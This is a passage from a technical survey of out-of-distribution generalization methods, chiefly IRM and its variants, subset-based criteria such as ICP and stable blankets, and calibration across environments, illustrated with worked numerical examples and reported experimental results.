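The probabilities in the columns for X2 change a lot across the three training environments, but they never cross 1/2. The best guess given X2 is therefore X2 in each of them, and IRM with the 0–1 loss accepts Phi(X) = X2. It also accepts X1, but selects X2 because X2 has the higher average training accuracy, 80%.

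Ordinary training with the 0–1 loss gives the same predictor as IRM here, because the rule that outputs X2 has the highest average accuracy on the training environments of the 16 possible rules that map the two inputs to a prediction.

Kühne and colleagues use the example to show that a criterion for functions can be weaker than the subset criterion, which accepts only {X1}. But a subset method that required only a stable best guess would make the same mistake and accept {X2}. The example is therefore a good reason not to use the 0–1 loss in IRM, but little evidence about criteria for functions. Their fix is to use a loss whose best prediction is the mean, such as squared error or cross-entropy. The mean of Y given X2 = 1 falls from 0.79 to 0.61 during training, so IRM then rejects X2 and still accepts X1.

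The scalar requirement would also have ruled out X2. With squared loss, the only predictor based on X2 alone that meets it in all three environments always predicts 0. So a stable decision does not guarantee a zero derivative.

### Two bits and a scalar multiplier

IRMv1 uses the scalar requirement, and Kamath and colleagues show that this can lead it to choose a poor predictor even with unlimited data. They use the two-bit version of Colored MNIST with a more reliable digit, which disagrees with Y 10% of the time in every environment. The color disagrees with Y 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

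The table shows each predictor for a digit of +1, and the signs reverse for a digit of −1. The losses are half the squared error. "Scalar IRM" minimizes the training loss among predictors that satisfy the scalar requirement exactly.

| Predictor | Prediction if the color agrees | Prediction if the color disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
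| Exact IRM (digit only) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scalar IRM relies on color more than ordinary training does, and its test loss is higher. Increasing the penalty weight λ in IRMv1 moves the solution steadily from ordinary training toward scalar IRM, so the predictor depends increasingly on color.

The extra solution satisfies the scalar IRM constraint because two errors cancel. In the environment with a color error rate of 20%, the mean of Y for a digit of +1 is 0.946 when the color agrees and 0.385 when it disagrees. Scalar IRM predicts 0.956 and 0.294, which is slightly too high in the common case and much too low in the rare one. Shrinking all predictions slightly would help in the common case as much as it would hurt in the rare one, so the derivative with respect to the multiplier is zero.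 The errors also cancel at an error rate of 25%, where the two means are 0.929 and 0.5.

It is not a coincidence that the errors cancel in both environments. Let u be the size of the prediction when digit and color agree, let v be its size when they disagree, and let q be the color's error rate. Digit and color agree with probability 0.9 − 0.8q, and the scalar requirement for squared loss becomes

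u·(0.9 − q) − u²·(0.9 − 0.8q) + v·(q − 0.1) − v²·(0.1 + 0.8q) = 0

The left side is a straight line in q. If it is zero at two error rates, it is zero at all of them, so data from a third or a hundredth color error rate add no constraint. Collecting the terms with and without q gives two equations:

(v − u)·(1 − 0.8·(u + v)) = 0

0.9·(u − u²) − 0.1·(v + v²) = 0

If u = v, the prediction depends only on the digit, and the shared value is 0 or 0.8. Otherwise u + v = 1.25, which gives u = 0.956 and v = 0.294, or the same two numbers swapped. Only the solutions with u = v satisfy the exact IRM constraint, because the others depend on both bits, and the mean of Y given both bits changes with q.

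Extra environments can still change which of the four solutions has the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues find that scalar IRM selects the digit only if the color's average error rate in training lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. Below that range it selects the solution in the table, and above that range it selects the swapped one.

Repeating the algebra with other error rates for the digit shows that the extra solutions exist only when the digit predicts the wrong label less than about 14.6% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST the rate is 25%, so scalar IRM finds the right predictor there.

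The extra solution also shows that the scalar requirement does not imply a stable decision. If the color's error rate falls to 5%, the color becomes more reliable than the digit, so the best guess when they disagree switches from the digit to the color, but the derivative is still zero.

Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on the corresponding images, with 100 random choices of settings. On the original problem, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. On the version with the more reliable digit, the two did about equally well, although the theory for unlimited data predicts a higher test loss for IRMv1. IRMv1's failure became more apparent when the network processed the gray image and the color separately, which brings the problem closer to two clean bits.

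### Richer classifiers

The weakness comes from the single multiplier, so one possible fix is a richer w. A linear w with more inputs doesn't help, because it allows the same predictors as a scalar w.

A nonlinear w does help. Suppose w may add a multiple of the cube of the prediction to the prediction itself. The best w must then satisfy two equations in each environment:

mean of f·(Y − f) = 0

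mean of f³·(Y − f) = 0

In the two-bit problem, errors that cancel when weighted by u and v also cancel when weighted by u³ and v³ only if the two predictions have the same size or one of them is zero. The solution with 0.956 and 0.294 therefore fails. Checking the remaining cases leaves only the digit and the constant 0, as under the exact criterion. More complicated problems could need more such terms, and an unrestricted w would bring back the nested optimization that IRMv1 was meant to avoid.

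### Changed penalties

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) raise a different problem with the IRMv1 penalty in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. They prove that if the training losses add up to at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the derivative changes with the multiplier. A large network that fits the training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. The penalty may become large only in the test environment.

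Yoshida and Slavakis change the IRMv1 penalty in two steps. First, they square the derivative for each example and then average over the environment, whereas IRMv1 averages first and then squares. Their version gives a value at least as large. Second, they either give the environment with the largest penalty extra weight and the others negative weight, or add the variance of the penalties across environments. Both options borrow from REx and are meant to imitate environments more extreme than those in the training data. In their experiments on simulated data and four image datasets, the method had better accuracy and calibration than other variants of IRM.

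The new penalty is not zero for a stable predictor when the outcome is noisy. In the two-bit problem, the digit predictor has a derivative of −0.16 in the 90% of cases where it is right and 1.44 in the other 10%. These average to zero, but their squares average to 0.23. The faulty solution's squared derivatives average 0.09 in one training environment and 0.11 in the other, so the first step alone favors it. Comparing the environments favors the digit, whose penalty is the same in both. The two predictors have equal penalties only when the environment where the faulty solution has the larger penalty gets a weight of about 7.5 and the other about −6.5. The repair is meant for networks that overfit the training data and should not be relied on to remove the extra solutions.

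Other forms of the penalty exist, including one in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025). But according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, researchers typically use the original, IRMv1, with its multiplier fixed at 1.

### Calibration in every environment

A predictor of probabilities is calibrated if the outcome occurs in 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9, and likewise for every other value. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes requiring this in each environment separately. In the paper's example, a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals.

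Requiring a predictor to be calibrated in every training environment is another form of the mean requirement. Let f be a predictor of a yes-or-no outcome Y, and suppose the mean of Y given f(X) is the same in every training environment. Replacing each value of f by that mean gives a predictor that is calibrated in all of them, and Wald and colleagues prove that its squared error is no higher than that of f in any of them. Conversely, if f is calibrated in every training environment, the mean of Y given f(X) is f(X) in each one, so it is the same in all of them.

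The scalar requirement lets errors at one predicted value cancel errors at another, while calibration requires the error to average zero at each value. In the two-bit problem, the faulty solution is not calibrated because it is too confident when the color agrees and not confident enough when it disagrees. The predictor that uses only the digit is calibrated, and Wald and colleagues report that requiring calibration gives the correct classifier in this problem.

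Calibration also has the advantage that it can be measured on a trained model. Wald and colleagues suggest choosing among models by their average calibration error across environments, adjusting a trained model's outputs, or adding a calibration penalty to the training loss. The model also needs a low training loss, because a constant prediction equal to the mean of Y is calibrated whenever that mean is the same in every environment.

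For numerical outcomes, Wald and colleagues require the predictor to output a variance as well as a mean, and both must match the data. This is stricter than requiring only the mean to match. In the running example, a predictor using only X1 would fail this requirement for the same reason that {X1} fails ICP.

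## When the inputs are mixtures of the variables that matter

A subset method can only keep or drop columns, not create new ones. This limitation does not matter in the running example, because X1 is a column of the data. The function criterion has its clearest advantage when a stable variable exists but no single column contains it.

### The running example at a 45-degree angle

Suppose the instruments in the running example record two mixtures instead of X1 and X2 themselves:

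U1 = (X1 + X2)/√2

U2 = (X1 − X2)/√2

The mixing loses no information, since X1 = (U1 + U2)/√2 and X2 = (U1 − U2)/√2. It only rotates the axes by 45 degrees and flips the sign of one.

The covariance of U1 with Y is 3s/√2 and the variance of U1 is (5s + 1)/2, so the least-squares coefficient for U1 alone is 3√2·s/(5s + 1). For U2 alone it is −√2·s/(s + 1), and both coefficients depend on s.

| Predictor uses | Coefficients, s = 10 | Coefficients, s = 20 | Errors |
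|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | 20 and 40 |
| U1 | 0.832 | 0.840 | 2.4 and 4.4 |
| U2 | −1.286 | −1.347 | 10.9 and 21.0 |
| U1 and U2 | 0.707 and −0.579 | 0.707 and −0.640 | 0.91 and 0.95 |
| (U1 + U2)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |

All the variables are Gaussian, so the mean of Y given any subset is linear, and its coefficients determine whether the subset passes. {U1} and {U2} both fail. The pair also fails, because its coefficient on U2 changes across environments. Only the empty set passes, so the best subset predictor is the constant 0, whose error is 2s.

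IRM gives the same predictor as before. For linear predictors, it requires the prediction times the error to average zero in each environment, and neither quantity depends on whether the columns are the original variables or mixtures of them. The only two solutions are still the constant 0 and X1, now written as (U1 + U2)/√2. The error of X1 is s, half that of the constant, and it stays at s however X2 changes.

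The result is the same at every angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees. As the previous section showed, a column c1·X1 + c2·X2 has a stable relation to Y only if c2 = 0 or c1 = −2·c2, and in the second case it does not help predict Y. In practice, a slight mixture does little harm. If the axes are off by one degree, the coefficient on the column nearest to X1 is 0.9995 to four decimals in both environments. Any realistic test would accept that column, and the resulting predictor would give X2 a weight of only 0.017.

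At 45 degrees, a test could easily accept U1 as well, and the resulting predictor can have a large error. U1's coefficient changes by only 0.008 between the environments. With 1,000 observations from each, a standard test at the 5% level would detect that change about one time in ten, and it would need about 20,000 from each to detect it four times in five. The same test would reject the pair about nine times in ten, because the pair's prediction errors are much smaller. So a method that compares only coefficients would usually reject the pair and choose {U1}. On the pooled data this gives roughly 0.59·X1 + 0.59·X2. If someone then holds X2 at 10 while s = 10, the expected squared error is about 47, against 10 for X1.

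The residual variances for {U1} are 2.4 and 4.4, so a test that also compared variances would reject {U1}. But it would also reject X1 in the original columns.

IRM has a similar difficulty with limited data. For the pooled predictor based on U1, the average product of prediction and error is only about 0.12 away from zero in each environment. That is smaller than its sampling error with 1,000 observations, which is about 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. IRM's advantage here is that its candidates include the right answer, not that it needs less data to find it.

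### The theorem for linearly mixed columns

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear IRM can recover a stable relation from mixed columns. They assume the following:

- Y = γ·Z1 + ε, where Z1 is a vector of stable variables. The noise ε averages zero and is independent of Z1 in every environment.
- The columns are X = S(Z1, Z2), where S is a fixed matrix. Z2 contains the other variables, which may depend on Z1 and ε in any way.
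- Some matrix recovers Z1 from X exactly.
- The training environments are numerous and varied enough.

The last assumption needs a precise form. Let d be the number of columns and r the rank of Phi, meaning the number of independent combinations of columns that Phi keeps. For every non-zero vector x, the vectors

E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε]

from the training environments must together span more than d − r dimensions. Under these assumptions, a linear predictor w on top of Phi satisfies the normal equations in every training environment if and only if it is invariant across all environments that may occur.

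Let v be the coefficients of the predictor on the original columns, and let c be the coefficients for computing γ·Z1 from X.

1. Since Y = c·X + ε, the average of X times (v·X − Y) in environment e equals E_e[XXᵀ](v − c) − E_e[Xε].
2. The normal equations say that Phi maps this vector to zero in every training environment.
3. The vectors that Phi maps to zero fill only d − r dimensions.
4. If v differed from c, the variety assumption with x = v − c would make these vectors span more than d − r dimensions, which is impossible. So v = c, and the prediction is γ·Z1.

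Unlike the corresponding theorem for ICP, the theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or a particular kind of intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that the variety condition fails only for exceptional sets of covariance matrices.

The running example is one of the exceptions. With r = 1 and x = −c, which corresponds to the constant predictor 0, the vector in the original columns is −(s, 2s). It lies on the same line for every s, so these vectors span only one dimension however many values of s the training data cover, and the condition requires two. This is why the constant 0 passes IRM's test alongside X1.

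Two limits of the theorem matter more in practice. It does not apply when a hidden variable affects both Z1 and Y, because ε is then not independent of Z1. It also covers only linear mixing with a linear Phi. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate a similar condition for nonlinear functions but could not prove that it usually holds.

### Tests with mixed and unmixed columns

The 2019 simulations with ten stable and ten unstable variables put this to the test. Three yes-or-no choices gave eight set-ups:

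- The method received the variables themselves, or an orthogonal mixture of them.
- A hidden ten-dimensional variable influenced X1, Y and X2, or had no effect.
- The environments changed the noise in Y and left the noise in X2 at variance 1, or the reverse.

Whichever noise changed had a standard deviation of 0.2, 2 and 5 in the three environments. Arjovsky and colleagues used the third environment to choose IRMv1's penalty weight. For the mixed set-ups, they converted the estimated coefficients back to the original variables and compared them with the true ones.

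IRMv1 had the smallest errors in all eight set-ups, but ICP was unlikely to do well because only one of them satisfies its assumptions. In the four mixed set-ups, no column isolates a stable variable. In three of the others, the noise in Y changes, a hidden variable affects both Y and its causes, or both. The comparison is good evidence that IRMv1 can handle linear mixtures, including when there is a hidden variable, which its theorem does not cover. It is weaker evidence about subset methods in general.

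Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), including several of the inventors of IRM, repeated the comparison of mixed and unmixed columns on three small problems in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. Because of the mixing, they left out ICP and other methods that select columns. Their first problem is similar to the running example, with five stable and five unstable variables. The table gives its mean squared errors in three environments. The last row is for ordinary training on data in which the unstable variables are shuffled and therefore useless.

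| Method | Unmixed columns | Mixed columns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.62, 14.25, 24.22 | 1.61, 14.23, 24.14 |
| IRMv1 | 0.20, 11.98, 21.27 | 0.19, 11.92, 21.08 |
| ANDMask | 0.11, 11.39, 20.28 | 0.07, 12.13, 21.52 |
| Best achievable | 0.05, 11.27, 19.93 | 0.05, 11.24, 20.06 |

Mixing makes no difference to IRMv1, as expected from the algebra. The other two problems are classification tasks in which the stable signal is weak. With three environments, IRMv1 misclassified between 42% and 50% of examples in both, whether or not the inputs were mixed, although a perfect rule exists.

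Even a method that learns a function of all the columns, such as ANDMask, can be sensitive to whether the columns are mixed. ANDMask updates a weight only when its gradients from most environments agree in sign, and mixing the columns changes those signs. On the third problem, given more environments, ANDMask did well with unmixed columns and failed with mixed ones, while IRMv1 did equally well with both.

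*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) uses the same tests but omits both the mixed and unmixed versions of the first problem. It leaves them out because the noise in Y changes between environments, so the distribution of Y given the stable variables changes too. The dispute over whether invariance should apply to means or to whole distributions therefore also affects the choice of benchmarks.

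### Images and text

A photograph is the extreme case of mixing, and Colored MNIST is a simple example of what selecting a subset of the inputs can't do. A red digit has its ink in the red channel and a green digit in the green channel, so keeping either channel or both reveals the color. Adding the two channels pixel by pixel hides the color and keeps the shape. The useful input is a sum of columns, as in the rotated running example.

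Text is a partial exception. If the columns are positions in a sentence, the same column contains different words in different texts, and selecting columns makes no more sense than it does for pixels. If the columns count words, some of them mean something on their own. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from, or is neutral to another. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are more common in the contradictory pairs, and a subset method could drop the columns that count them. But the relation between two sentences depends on how their words fit together, which word counts don't record. Dropping "never" also discards a word that sometimes creates the contradiction.

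### Recovering the variables first

Those who favor subsets can reply that one should first recover the underlying variables from the columns, then select among them. In the rotated example, this means computing X1 and X2 from U1 and U2, then testing them. This is a good reply, but the approach loses two of the practical advantages of subsets. Computing X1 requires measuring both columns, and an auditor has to check a list of learned quantities.

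Recovering the original variables also requires assumptions, because the columns alone don't show which rotation is the right one. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister partly address the problem of mixed inputs with invariant subspaces, which can exist even when the relation between Y and every subset changes. Their method needs to split the inputs into perpendicular parts that are always uncorrelated. The running example has no such split, because the uncorrelated directions at s = 10 differ slightly from those at s = 20. The method's invariant part in this example is the constant 0, with or without the rotation.

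*Invariant-feature subspace recovery* looks for directions that the environments leave alone. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, assume two classes, stable features whose distribution within each class is the same everywhere, unstable features whose distribution varies, and columns that are an invertible linear mixture of both. Their first algorithm has three steps:

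1. Compute the average of the columns over the examples of one class, separately in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ. Only the unstable features can cause such differences.
3. Keep the combinations of columns that do not vary along those directions, and run ordinary training on them.

A second algorithm compares covariances instead of averages and needs only two environments, as long as the variances of the unstable features differ between them. Neither algorithm uses IRM's nonconvex search, because both find the directions with a standard matrix calculation and then solve a convex training problem.

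*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to numerical outcomes by comparing the averages of all examples in each environment. In one variant of the running example, all noise variances are 1 and each environment adds its own shift to X2. If the shift is 0 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and the columns are rotated as before, the average of U1 is 2.83 higher in the second environment and the average of U2 is 2.83 lower. The average of U1 + U2 is the same in both, and U1 + U2 is proportional to X1, so the averages from two environments are enough to undo the rotation.

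In the original running example the same idea fails. Every column has mean zero in both environments, so there are no differences in means to use. The covariances do not help either, because the variance of c1·X1 + c2·X2 rises by 10·((c1 + c2)² + c2²) from s = 10 to s = 20, which is positive unless c1 and c2 are both zero. The method requires the stable variable to have the same distribution in every environment, which IRM does not, and here the variance of X1 changes.

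For real images and text, the mixing is not linear, so Wang and colleagues apply the two algorithms to the features that a trained neural network computes in its last hidden layer. They treat each value of a known misleading attribute as an environment. The attribute is the background (land or water) in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures; gender in CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair color; and the presence of a negation word in MultiNLI. The table shows the lowest accuracy across the combinations of label and attribute.

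| Dataset | Ordinary training | Then comparing averages | Then comparing covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

Average accuracy stayed within about a point of the original or improved, except on CelebA, where comparing covariances lowered it from 95.1% to 90.1%. The gains in worst-group accuracy mostly vanish when the network was already trained to minimize the loss of the worst group. On Waterbirds, that training alone gives 90.8%, and adding the two algorithms gives 90.4% and 91.0%. Much of the benefit comes from the attribute labels, but the method does not need many of them. With labels for only 10% of the Waterbirds training images, comparing averages reached 73.4%.

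### Nonlinear mixtures

Lu and colleagues go further and try to undo a nonlinear mixture. Their method, iCaRL, first trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that represents the columns with fewer hidden variables. It then tests pairs of those variables to find the causes of Y and trains a predictor on the causes alone.

The second step uses the fact that, in a causal graph, two causes of the same outcome become more dependent once the outcome is known. For example, if a harvest was good despite a drought, fertilizer is a likely explanation. Under the paper's assumptions, this increase in dependence occurs only when both variables are causes of Y, so the test needs at least two causes of Y.

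The guarantee for the first step assumes the mixing is the same in all environments and maps different hidden values to different columns. The distribution of the hidden variables given Y and the environment must belong to a broad exponential family and vary enough across combinations of Y and environment. Lu and colleagues also rule out unobserved common causes. The recovered variables may then be reordered and on distorted scales, but they stay separate from one another. This is enough for selection, because a flexible predictor can undo the distortion.

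The simulation starts from a variant of the running example in which X1 has variance 1 and the noise in Y is zero, so Y equals X1 exactly. Only the noise in X2 varies, with standard deviation 0.2 and 2 in the training environments and 100 in the test environment. The table gives test errors.

| Columns | Ordinary training | IRM | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten linear mixtures | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
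| Ten nonlinear mixtures | 220.8 | 149.6 | 28.2 |

Y has variance 1 in every environment, so always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. By that standard, iCaRL learned nothing useful in the first two cases and did much worse than a constant in the third. It was still far ahead of the other methods in the nonlinear case, where Lu and colleagues call the gain very clear. Replacing iCaRL's autoencoder with a standard one, which has no guarantee of separating the variables, raised the nonlinear error to 1,175.

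Lu and colleagues also report that ICP found no parent of Y here, even when its inputs were X1 and X2 themselves, so mixing can't explain the failure. Neither X1 nor the noise in Y changes between the two training environments, so Y has the same distribution in both. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, which makes ICP's intersection of accepted subsets empty. Choosing the most predictive accepted subset would have given X1 and an error of zero.

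iCaRL does better on images. In a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing and shoes, it reached 73.6% test accuracy, compared with 55.3% for IRM and 74.7% for ordinary training on gray images. On the digits, altering a recovered variable that iCaRL labeled a cause changed the digit's shape, while altering one labeled an effect changed only the color.

Separating the variables is not enough to identify the stable one. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) constructs two worlds with two binary inputs and identical pooled data. In one, the first input agrees with Y 75% of the time everywhere, while the second agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other world, the second input agrees 85% of the time everywhere, while the first agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Without environment labels, no method can tell these worlds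 apart.

Lin and colleagues also made images for the second world, with digit shape as the unstable input and color as the stable one. IRM with environment labels reached 84.7% test accuracy, and a method that guesses the environments reached 17.8%. They suggest using other information recorded with each example, such as its time or location, to infer the environments.

### Selecting variables for an agent

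*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies both approaches to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. The environments are versions of one task that look different but work the same way, such as a simulated robot filmed against different backgrounds.

When each input column is one of the variables, the researchers use ICP. One run finds the causes of the reward, the next finds the causes of those variables one step earlier, and so on. The agent needs the whole chain to predict future rewards. When it balances a pole on a cart, for example, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their velocities. The theory assumes that variables affect one another only from one time step to the next, and that each environment intervenes on a single variable.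 In a test with three variables, ICP dropped the irrelevant one, and the resulting predictor had no error when the researchers set that variable to new values. A regression on all three had errors that could grow without limit.

When the inputs are images, Zhang and colleagues train a network instead of running ICP on recovered variables. The network computes a state that predicts the next state and the reward. They also train a second network to predict the environment from that state, and train the first to make that prediction fail. A separate part of the model encodes whatever is specific to one environment.

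With two background colors in training and two new ones in the test, this method predicted the robot's movements better than pooled training. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly, and the researchers found IRM very sensitive to its settings. But hiding the environment from the learned state works only if the stable variables have similar distributions everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this condition fails in the running example, where the variance of X1 reveals the environment.

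## When a combination is stable only while the shifts keep their pattern

Learning a function helps with mixed columns because it can combine several unstable columns into one stable quantity. But that quantity may be stable only as long as two columns shift together. Kühne and colleagues give the clearest example, which is also the best argument for restricting a predictor to a subset of the columns.

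### A shift that cancels

The example has one outcome and two inputs:

- Y is noise.
- X1 is d + Y + noise.
- X2 is d + noise.

The three noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The shift d differs between environments, but within one environment the same d enters both inputs. An example is a scale with a drifting zero, where Y is an object's weight minus the average weight, X1 is the reading with the object on the scale, and X2 is the reading of the empty scale.

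The stable blanket can include a child of Y only if no environment disturbs it. Y has no parents, and the environments disturb its only child, X1, so the stable blanket is empty. The empty set and {X2} both pass the subset criterion, because X2 has no connection to Y. Both give the prediction 0, with an expected squared error of 1. Every subset containing X1 fails, because the mean of Y given X1 is (X1 − d)/2 and d changes between environments.

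Subtracting X2 from X1 removes d, much as one subtracts the reading of the empty scale:

X1 − X2 = Y + (noise in X1) − (noise in X2)

The difference X1 − X2 has variance 3 and covariance 1 with Y. The best prediction from it is (X1 − X2)/3, and the expected squared error is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 whatever d is. This function satisfies the IRM constraint and ranks above the constant under the IRM objective, because the constant's error is 1.

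A stricter requirement on the function would not change the result, because the distribution of Y given the prediction, the distributions of the prediction and the error, and the expected loss do not change across the training environments. REx, which compares losses, and HSIC-X, which compares errors, would therefore accept the function too.

### Checking both criteria

With coefficients a1 and a2, the prediction error is

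(1 − a1)·Y − a1·(noise in X1) − a2·(noise in X2) − (a1 + a2)·d

Multiplying it by each input and averaging gives the two quantities that the linear criteria use:

mean of X1 × error = 1 − 2·a1 − (a1 + a2)·d²

mean of X2 × error = −a2 − (a1 + a2)·d²

The subset criterion requires this mean to be zero in every environment for each selected variable. For the pair {X1, X2}, two environments with different values of d² force a1 + a2 = 0. The lower line then gives a2 = 0, so a1 = 0 too. The pair fails because the upper line then equals 1 instead of 0. For X1 alone, the coefficient would have to be 1/(2 + d²), which changes with d. For X2 alone, the coefficient is 0, which gives the constant prediction again.

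IRM requires only that the two means, weighted by their coefficients, add up to zero:

a1 − 2·a1² − a2² − (a1 + a2)²·d² = 0

Two values of d² again force a2 = −a1, which leaves a1 − 3·a1² = 0, so a1 is 0 or 1/3. At (1/3, −1/3), the error has a mean product of 1/3 with both X1 and X2. Weighted by the coefficients, which have opposite signs, these products cancel in every environment.

In the two-bit problem of Kamath and colleagues, a similar cancellation let a bad predictor meet the scalar criterion but not the exact function criterion. Here the predictor based on X1 − X2 meets both, because the mean of Y given that difference is the same in every training environment.

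Ordinary training finds almost the same predictor as IRM. If the shifts average zero and their average square is V, the pooled least-squares coefficients are (1 + V)/(2 + 3V) on X1 and −V/(2 + 3V) on X2, or 0.344 and −0.313 at V = 10. Both methods rely on the difference between the inputs, unlike the subset method, so the example does not favor ordinary training over IRM.

### When the shifts come apart

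Kühne and colleagues then add environments in which independent noise of variance 1 replaces X1, while X2 keeps its shift.

1. The prediction becomes (new noise − d − noise in X2)/3, which is independent of Y.
2. Its expected square is (1 + 1 + d²)/9.
3. Y has variance 1 and is independent of the prediction, so the expected squared error is 1 + (2 + d²)/9.

That is about 1.2 at d = 0 and 12.3 at d = 10. The constant keeps its error of 1.

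This is a drastic change, because X1 no longer measures Y at all. A milder one leaves the equations alone but lets the two shifts differ. Let X1 shift by d1 and X2 by d2, and write D for d1 − d2. Then

X1 − X2 = D + Y + (noise in X1) − (noise in X2)

and subtracting a third of this from Y gives the error

(2/3)·Y − (1/3)·(noise in X1) + (1/3)·(noise in X2) − D/3

Its expected square is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 + D²/9, or

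2/3 + D²/9

The function beats the constant only while the shifts differ by less than about 1.73 (D² < 3). The size of the shifts does not matter. If both inputs shift by 1,000, the error stays at 2/3, but if one shifts by 1,000 and the other by 1,003, the error rises to 1.67.

A user who expects small differences between the shifts can still get some benefit from the inputs by trusting them less. The predictor k·(X1 − X2) has an expected squared error of

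(1 − k)² + 2k² + k²·D²

If D always lies between −T and T, the worst case is lowest at k = 1/(3 + T²), where it equals (2 + T²)/(3 + T²). This is below 1 for every T. At T = 2, the best choice is (X1 − X2)/7, with a worst case of 0.86, while (X1 − X2)/3 has a worst case of 1.11.

### Two worst cases, two optimal predictors

In this example, if d can be any number but always enters both inputs equally, the predictor (X1 − X2)/3 has the lowest worst-case error of all functions, including nonlinear ones. Its error is exactly 2/3 in every environment, and no function has a worst-case error below 2/3. Suppose d is drawn at random from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance V. Y and the inputs are then jointly Gaussian, so the pooled least-squares predictor has the lowest average error of all functions, (1 + 2V)/(2 + 3V). A function's worst-case error is at least its average error, so it is at least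 (1 + 2V)/(2 + 3V) for every V, and this bound approaches 2/3 as V grows.

Suppose independent noise may also replace X1. In those environments neither input carries information about Y, so no function has an error below 1, and the constant is optimal.

| What may happen after training | Worst case of (X1 − X2)/3 | Worst case of the constant 0 | Lowest worst case of a linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
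| The same shift in both inputs, of any size | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Shifts of any size that differ by at most 2 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Any shared shift, and noise may replace X1 | no limit | 1 | 1 |

In its own set of environments, each predictor is the best one available, and the training data are the same in all three rows.

### When the stable blanket has the lowest worst case

Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest worst-case risk among all functions if either of two strong-intervention conditions holds. One, which came up in the comparison of the two criteria, requires a counterpart for every environment. In the counterpart, the stable blanket has the same distribution, and the excluded variables add no information about Y. The other condition is easier to check against a graph. It has two parts:

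- If a child of Y lies downstream of an intervened child, the environments can also intervene on it directly.
- For every environment, there is another in which independent noise replaces all the intervened children of Y and all other equations stay the same.

This condition implies the one about counterparts. No variable in the stable blanket is downstream of an intervened child, so replacing those children doesn't change the blanket's distribution. The replacement also removes the arrows from Y into the excluded variables. Any remaining path between Y and those variables goes through variables that a predictor may already use.

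The five-input graph from the discussion of the stable blanket meets the graphical part of the condition, because X4 is an intervened child of Y and X5, which is downstream of X4, is not a child of Y. The cancelling example also meets it once the environments that replace X1 with noise are included.

Strong interventions only have to be possible, so most environments can be mild as long as each has a strong counterpart among those that may occur. Kühne and colleagues describe a health setting where this is plausible. The children of a health outcome are sensor readings or patient questionnaires, manipulating one does not affect the others, and someone could turn all the manipulable ones into noise at once.

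The conditions usually fail if the environments contain only shifts of limited size. In linear models, however, interventions that grow without limit are enough. The theorem still holds if the best possible predictor's advantage over the stable blanket shrinks to zero along some sequence of environments. In the linear simulation with five inputs, X4 contributes a precision of 49 to a prediction of Y. Adding independent noise of variance 100 to X4 reduces this to about 0.02. The best possible error in that environment is 0.0831, compared with 0.0833 for the stable blanket.

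### Where the graphical condition fails

The earlier example of an instrument with an unreliable mode shows that the first part of the condition matters. X1 is the instrument's report of Y, and X2 = 1 marks the mode in which that report is wrong with probability p below 1/2. The environments control X2 but not X1, so X1 is a child of Y that is downstream of an intervened child but is not intervened on directly in any environment.

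The stable blanket's constant prediction has an expected squared error of 1/4, and the rule that follows X1, with less confidence when X2 = 1, does better in every environment. When X2 = 1, that rule is off by p with probability 1 − p and off by 1 − p with probability p, so its expected squared error is

(1 − p)·p² + p·(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

When X2 = 0 the rule makes no error, so its overall risk never exceeds p(1 − p), which is less than 1/4. Strong interventions on X2 do not help the stable blanket here, because X1 still matches Y most of the time even if a coin flip sets X2.

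For every graph that breaks the graphical condition, Kühne and colleagues construct a model with squared loss in which some function has a lower risk than the stable blanket in every environment. Other models with the same graph have no such function. For example, if the parents of Y determine Y exactly, the stable blanket predicts Y without error, so no function can do better.

The subset approach also depends on a pattern persisting. After deployment, someone who intervenes on a variable may start to set it based on other variables, which adds arrows to the graph. The stable blanket stays the same if these new inputs include neither Y nor any variable that the blanket's removal step excluded. Kühne and colleagues consider this condition realistic when people act before they see the consequences, as when an applicant edits an application before submitting it. It is less realistic when people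 change one feature, watch how the system responds, and then change another. In that case, a set that was stable in training can become unstable.

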